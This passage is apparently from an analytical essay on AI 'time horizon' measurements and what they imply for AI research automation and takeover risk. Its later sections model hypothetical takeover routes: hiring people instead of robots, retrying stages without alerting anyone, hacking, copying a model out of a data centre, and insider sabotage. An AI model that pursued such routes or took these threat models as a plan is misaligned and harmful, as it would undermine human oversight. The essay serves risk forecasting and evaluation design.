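Those gaps could close quickly if horizons on internal work grew as fast as benchmark horizons. A 100-fold gap is less than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. More importantly, Naam claims that internal horizons are growing much more slowly. He says that between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon fell further behind both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart.

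OpenAI's published success rates suggest that the growth rate depends heavily on the reliability level. Curves through its March and October results give the following horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | a little over 2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost four times as fast as the 80% horizon because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% estimates are weak evidence on their own because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. But they are consistent with Naam's claim that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their ability to do longer tasks, and full automation needs both.

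Changes in the tasks could distort these trends in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks that would take a person the same time, which would hide some of the progress. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers could have learned which kinds of work agents do well and given them more of it. Testing each new model on the same sample of tasks would show how much of the improvement comes from better agents rather than better delegation.

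Experts work faster than newcomers, which explains part of the gap between benchmarks and internal work. It does not explain the slow growth, because the doubling time stays the same if the ratio between experts' and newcomers' times is constant.

A better reason to doubt that Naam's figures describe AI's effect on research is that people can help agents when they get stuck. An agent that does four hours of work and then needs a five-minute correction hasn't completed the task on its own, but it has still saved most of the time. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and in one question the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies that they think six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, or about two thirds more work per person. The choice was hypothetical, and even a correct answer would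 concern researchers' output, not the pace of progress. Still, it suggests that agents with short autonomous horizons can be very useful.

### Would faster research lift the lagging domains?

The argument's third step assumes that AI research is what holds the lagging domains back. If T is the time a domain would need at ordinary speed, s is the share of that time that research can't shorten, and research becomes a times as fast, the new time is

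T × (s + (1 − s)/a)

With a tenfold speed-up, a 23-month lag falls to about ten weeks if s is zero, six months if s is 20%, and more than a year if s is 50%. Even infinitely fast AI research would leave a lag of almost a year if s is 50%.

Computer use should have a small s, because developers can build practice tasks for it on ordinary computers. But OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments, so they are still weak at the work that would spread faster progress to new domains. The gap between software and computer use did not clearly narrow from early 2025 to mid-2026, even though that period includes most of Anthropic's acceleration.

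Physical domains differ in whether people can run trials in parallel. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars could do that in 30 hours each, so money and the number of cars limit the test more than time does. But a laboratory method that needs ten rounds of three-day cultures, each depending on the result of the last, takes a month however many laboratories take part.

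Better research could reduce s itself. Researchers might find training methods that need fewer examples, or build simulations accurate enough to replace many physical trials. This is the best reply to the objection about data, and progress in AI has often come from needing less of some scarce input. But someone still has to check a simulation against the real world, and neither method makes a cautious customer or a government agency decide faster. Faster AI research would probably bring every domain forward, but least where people have to wait for physical processes or for one another.

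Acceleration could also increase risk before the slow domains catch up, because developers would have less time to study each new model. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to make the full potential acceleration in pretraining safe. If progress doubled in speed, then by the end of a six-month safety study, the newest model would be ahead of the one studied by what used to be a year of progress.

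## Whether a single headline horizon misstates the risk

A forecaster would need only one time horizon if faster AI research improved every other skill at once, but has to combine horizons from several domains if it improves some skills slowly. A route to harm that requires several skills becomes possible only when AI acquires the last of them. When several routes exist, the danger begins when the first becomes possible.

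To estimate the wait for one skill, let r be the horizon that the route requires, h the current horizon and d the doubling time. The horizon has to double log₂(r/h) times, so

waiting time = d · log₂(r/h)

The wait is zero if h is already at least as long as r. A route's wait is the longest wait among the skills it requires, and the first danger arrives after the shortest wait among the routes.

### A hypothetical case

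Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a route to takeover requires research coding, computer use and physical work.

| Skill | Current horizon | Required horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research coding | 16 hours | 160 hours | 4 months | 13 months |
| Computer use | 20 minutes | 8 hours | 4 months | 18 months |
| Physical work | 1 hour | 40 hours | 20 months | 106 months |

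The route opens after 106 months, or almost nine years. Someone who looked only at coding would expect it to open after 13 months.

Some of these skills may have substitutes. The system doesn't need a mouse if it can reach the services it needs through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests directly to another. Its 16-hour coding horizon would already cover the eight hours of work. Hired workers could also replace the robots. Suppose recruiting and directing them requires a horizon of 16 hours, and the system's current horizon for this skill is two hours and doubles every five months. The system would reach the required horizon after 15 months.

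| Means available | Last skill to arrive | Route opens after |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and robots | Physical work | 106 months |
| Programming interface and robots | Physical work | 106 months |
| Mouse and hired people | Computer use | 18 months |
| Programming interface and hired people | Directing people | 15 months |

Finding an alternative to using a mouse makes no difference while the system still needs robots, because the ability to do physical work arrives much later. Hiring people instead of using robots brings the date forward by more than seven years, although those people can refuse, ask questions or go to the police. Even so, a forecaster who overlooked the option of hiring people would make a much bigger mistake than one who misjudged the coding horizon by a factor of two, which shifts the wait for coding by only four months.

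Suppose another route requires only hacking, with a current horizon of 10 hours, a required horizon of 20 hours and a doubling time of five months. This route becomes possible after five months. The 13-month wait for coding is 93 months shorter than the wait for the original route with robots, but eight months longer than the wait for the hacking route. So a single headline horizon can overstate the risk from one route while understating the overall risk.

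The formula is most sensitive to the growth rate of slow-growing skills. METR's two analyses of Tesla's driving system gave doubling times of 14 and 20 months. If the time horizon for physical work doubled every 14 months instead of every 20, AI would reach the required level after 75 months, almost three years sooner.

Uncertainty about when skills will arrive also shifts the expected dates. Suppose each of two skills is equally likely to arrive after one year or after three, independently of the other. Each arrives after two years on average, but a route that needs both opens after two and a half years on average, because it can't open until the later skill arrives. If each skill is enough to open a route by itself, the first route opens after a year and a half on average. A forecaster who uses a single best guess for each skill in the formula will therefore tend to predict that any one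 route will open too early and that the first danger will appear too late. Both errors shrink if the skills tend to arrive together, which is likely when the same general-purpose models supply most of them.

### When every stage has to succeed

The formula counts a skill as available once its 50% horizon reaches the required length, but the model still fails half its attempts at that length. If a plan has three independent stages, each as long as the model's 50% horizon for that kind of work, all three succeed in 12.5% of attempts (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

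For the whole plan to work half the time, each stage has to succeed 79% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizons would have to be nearly five times as long, which takes about 2.2 more doublings. In the hypothetical case, this adds nine months to the wait for coding and computer use and 45 months to the wait for physical work.

Retries could make up for much of this. If the system can try each stage three times, and a failure neither alerts anyone nor spoils the next attempt, each stage succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole plan 67%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but METR's repeated runs often end the same way.

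It is less clear whether a single long task behaves like a chain of stages. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reviews the debate. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explained METR's data well. At a constant risk, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 12.5% of thirty-hour tasks, as if each were a chain of three ten-hour stages.

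Later analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and Ord changed his mind. Under the curves that one of these analyses found for the strongest models, the same agent would complete about 16 to 26% of thirty-hour tasks. Under METR's standard curve, which has a slope of 0.6, it would complete 28%.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a falling average doesn't show that the risk falls within any one task. Suppose an agent has a high, constant risk of failure on some tasks and a low, constant risk on others. It fails most of the high-risk tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on after many hours are mostly low-risk. The average risk falls even though the risk in each task never changes. Running the same tasks repeatedly can help to show whether the risk falls within tasks or only the mix of tasks changes.

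If an AI system fails mainly on tasks that don't suit it, a takeover plan made up of suitable tasks might work nearly every time, while a plan of the same length with one unsuitable task might never work. A defender couldn't tell from an average success rate which kind of plan the system had.

### How unequal growth widens a gap

In the hypothetical case, the coding horizon starts out 16 times as long as the horizon for physical work. Over 20 months, the coding horizon grows 32-fold to 512 hours, while the physical work horizon doubles to two hours. The ratio between them doubles every five months, reaching 256.

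Computer use grows as fast as coding in this example, so its horizon stays 48 times shorter. No fixed ratio works for physical work.

The formula is least reliable for long waits, because they depend on growth rates staying the same for years. By the time physical work reached 40 hours, the coding horizon would be 1.6 billion hours, or about 800,000 years of full-time work. Marcus mocks this kind of extrapolation by pointing out that a baby whose weight doubles in its first four months would weigh a trillion pounds by college if that continued. Either coding progress would slow long before then, or AI that good at research would probably speed up robotics. The 106 months are best read as a sign that physical work is far behind at current rates.

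There is little evidence from measurements on whether lagging skills catch up. In its comparison of domains, METR said it had data on very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

### A long horizon in chess

Chess programs plausibly have time horizons of years, but they aren't dangerous. Suppose that each doubling of thinking time makes a strong player 100 rating points better, and that a program is 1,000 points stronger than the player is with three hours for a game. The player would need ten doublings to match the program, or about 3,000 hours, which is a year and a half of full-time work on one game.

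These numbers are illustrative, and the real relationship is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu's speculative calculation gives modern programs horizons of decades. Epoch AI thinks this estimate is probably wrong, but notes that nobody has evidence of how well people play when given that long to think.

Even a chess horizon (h in the formula) of decades would not matter for takeover, because no route to takeover requires chess. A chess program can't rent a server or write an email, and getting better at chess wouldn't change that.

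Software is different because programs control so much else, including bank transfers, factories and the training of new AI systems. The model that writes the software is also more general than a chess program. Horizons grew quickly in mathematics and science questions too, so a longer software horizon is some evidence that a model has improved elsewhere, whereas a longer chess horizon is evidence only about chess. The evidence from software is weaker for skills that have less in common with text and code.

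### Is the software figure read too broadly?

Epoch AI, Marcus and Witkin all think a single headline horizon misstates the risk, but for different reasons. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. One reason it gave was that the one-hour figure applied to software tasks. By some measures, people can do only about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely, and software makes up an even smaller share.

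Its other reasons were reliability and context. Extending METR's curve to a 99% success rate reduced the best model's horizon from an hour to less than a minute. An AI answering an email about a possible job also needs context, such as whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free.

Missing context would also hinder a misaligned system that breaks into an unfamiliar organisation. It would be much less of a problem for an agent that a company had already given access to months of messages, code and internal documents. Epoch AI's argument is therefore more reassuring about outside attacks than about sabotage by agents a company already uses.

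Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low standard. When commentators worried in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, he replied that the suite would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, which probably work best in programming and mathematics. This is a reason to expect software to pull ahead of other domains.

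The reliability objection is strong when applied to whether AI can replace an employee, because the employer bears the consequences of its failures. It is weaker for activities such as fraud, where a failed attempt does the attacker little harm.

Marcus also made a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier essay on METR's work. He praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed, because METR rated difficulty by how long a task takes a person. For example, a payment-processing program took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, but much of that time could have gone into working through a 3,000-word specification, which a model reads in seconds. Human time predicts AI success fairly well across METR's software suite, so the objection is stronger for domains such as video questions and freelance programming jobs, where the measures of length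 that METR tried did not predict success well.

Witkin focuses on how realistic METR's tasks are. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that this should have been the main result. The models in that study are now old, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current ability, but his point about which result to emphasise still applies.

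He also found that 11 of the 35 task families he could check had public solutions, which models may have memorised. Memorised answers would make the software horizon too long, and by different amounts for different tasks. They would not help a model in a real operation, where nobody has published the solution.

METR's staff share several of these concerns. In a January post for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

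Kwa also warned against speculating about what a horizon of months or years would mean. METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's results can't distinguish these possibilities because none of the tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person. A takeover attempt that took months would probably also involve dealing with people, so even a very long software horizon wouldn't show whether a model could carry one out without regular feedback.

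A contributor to *the length of horizons*, an online discussion, says people want to know when AI will be able to take over the world, invent new science or automate AI R&D. The contributor thinks METR's benchmark is relevant to AI R&D, but this leaves the other two abilities without a comparable measure.

### What one consistent series is good for

METR's strongest reply is that software was not unusual among intellectual domains. METR also found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

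That reply is better evidence for rapid growth than for a single number. Doubling times in those domains ranged from two to six months. If both rates continued for two years, the fastest would multiply a horizon by 4,096 and the slowest by 16, a 256-fold difference in growth. METR also had data mainly on domains where AI was relatively strong. It noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly leave out.

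A single series is more useful for tracking change over time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most benchmarks become too easy soon after they appear, and that scores on their harder replacements aren't comparable. Someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have guessed the scores for 2015, but not that reading comprehension would improve quickly after 2016. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, so METR can plot GPT-2 and a modern model on the same chart. But Second Thoughts thinks people misread the original study as evidence that AI would replace most workers within five years.

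METR was also able to continue the series after changing its tasks, and the long-run doubling time stayed the same. This is partly because METR (2026) used its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trends. Still, METR would have had no long-run trend if it had started again with an unrelated score.

A consistent series makes forecasts easy to check. On 14 January, Cotra predicted METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. If the second-hand November figure of about a week is right, the horizon has reached her 80th percentile. The mistake would have been harder to notice and correct if she had predicted that AI would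 become "much better at programming".

One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) preferred METR's horizons because they provide base rates and have followed a relatively clean curve since 2024. Another pointed out that confirming a result in biology, chemistry or drug discovery can take months or years of laboratory work. A forecaster can use METR's curve for progress on the kinds of tasks it measures without assuming that it applies to these laboratory fields.

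Nguyen and Fithian say the chart has also helped to build support for slowing AI development, and they cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped to draw attention to climate change. Unlike the Keeling Curve, which records a physical quantity, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks. Carbon dioxide also mixes through the atmosphere, so measurements from one observatory can represent the whole planet fairly well, whereas software skill is much less representative of everything AI can do.

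### A horizon for each domain

An alternative to the headline number is to report each domain separately. Models' professional skills are uneven enough to make this worthwhile. The benchmark *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) tested models on difficult tasks from 11 fields. The best model scored 12% overall, while nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and GPT-6 Astra in materials science.

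These scores aren't time horizons, and the finance and law tasks may be harder than the others. Safety filters also lower some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, so Carbon may lead in biology partly because its filters are weaker. The publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells a newsletter and built the benchmark with 14 data companies, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers they need a new test.

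A useful profile would need more than a list of scores:

| Entry for each domain | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% horizons, with intervals | Current ability at two standards of reliability |
| Doubling time and the period it covers | Whether a gap is likely to grow |
| Success rates by task length | Whether length predicts difficulty in this domain |
| Whose working time, and the model's budget | Whether two domains are comparable |
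| Routes that require the skill, required horizons and substitutes | Whether the domain could determine when a route opens |

The success rates matter because a single horizon can hide an odd relationship between task length and difficulty, like the one in *OSWorld 2.0*. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two charts with any new set of time horizons, one showing how the time tasks take humans relates to their difficulty for AI and the other each model's success rate at every task length. Either chart could show that a horizon isn't a sensible measure for a domain.

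Some entries would need a measure other than a time horizon. Persuasion could be measured by how often people change their minds, and driving by the time between failures. METR's November tests of judgment also produced results that don't correspond to an obvious task length. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

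The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets it use more data than a time horizon can, but makes the result harder to interpret. The combined score also hides uneven progress across domains, which a profile would show, because a gain in mathematics can offset a lack of progress in computer use.

### What a profile would cost

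Human time is the main expense. Witkin reports that METR paid $50 to $100 an hour for attempts at its main set of tasks, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for quick successes. At those rates, the 2,529 hours behind the original study would cost between about $125,000 and $630,000. Repeating that work in eight domains would cost $1 million to $5 million, not counting the cost of building tasks and running models. Lawyers and surgeons would cost more than programmers, and longer tasks would add thousands of hours.

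Human baselines for eight domains would cost a lot for a nonprofit but very little for a leading AI company. OpenAI says that in October 2026, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use ran agents worth $23,000 a day at list prices. The baselines would cost as much as six weeks to seven months of that researcher's agent use.

Staff time may be scarcer than money. METR says that evaluating one model on its software suite involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. It has skipped some notable models because its capacity is limited. Eight suites of the same size would require about 8,000 runs per model, and more if evaluators tested several budgets.

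METR can't easily produce a horizon for each domain by dividing up its existing tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, an average of fewer than five each for software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Very high reliability would be far harder to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If a model passed 300 independent tasks without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 1%. Six ranges would require 1,800 tasks per domain, almost eight times as many as in all of TH1.1. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to contain mistakes. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

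A rough profile could still be useful because horizons vary so much between domains. Kwa says it makes little difference to the long-run trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Likewise, an evaluator would draw much the same conclusion about which comes later whether computer use lags software 30-fold or 60-fold. A twofold error changes the waiting time by one doubling time, which could be four months in a fast domain and 20 months in a slow one, so slow domains need more precise measurement.

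This suggests measuring the skills AI is most likely to acquire last on the most worrying routes, instead of giving every domain the same budget. In the hypothetical case with robots, a perfect measurement of the coding horizon would not change the route's estimated date. A better estimate for physical work could change it by years, and a small study of how well AI directs hired people could change it by even more.

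The required horizon, r, would remain the weakest part of the calculation. Evaluators can measure h by testing models and estimate d by repeating the tests, but nobody can safely run a takeover to time its stages. Expert estimates such as the 3,000 hours in Dean's security poll could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large would shift the date by 13 months if horizons double every four months, or by five and a half years if they double every 20 months. Exercises in isolated test environments could narrow the range for individual steps, such as copying a model out of a well-defended data centre, even if they couldn't produce an estimate for the whole route.
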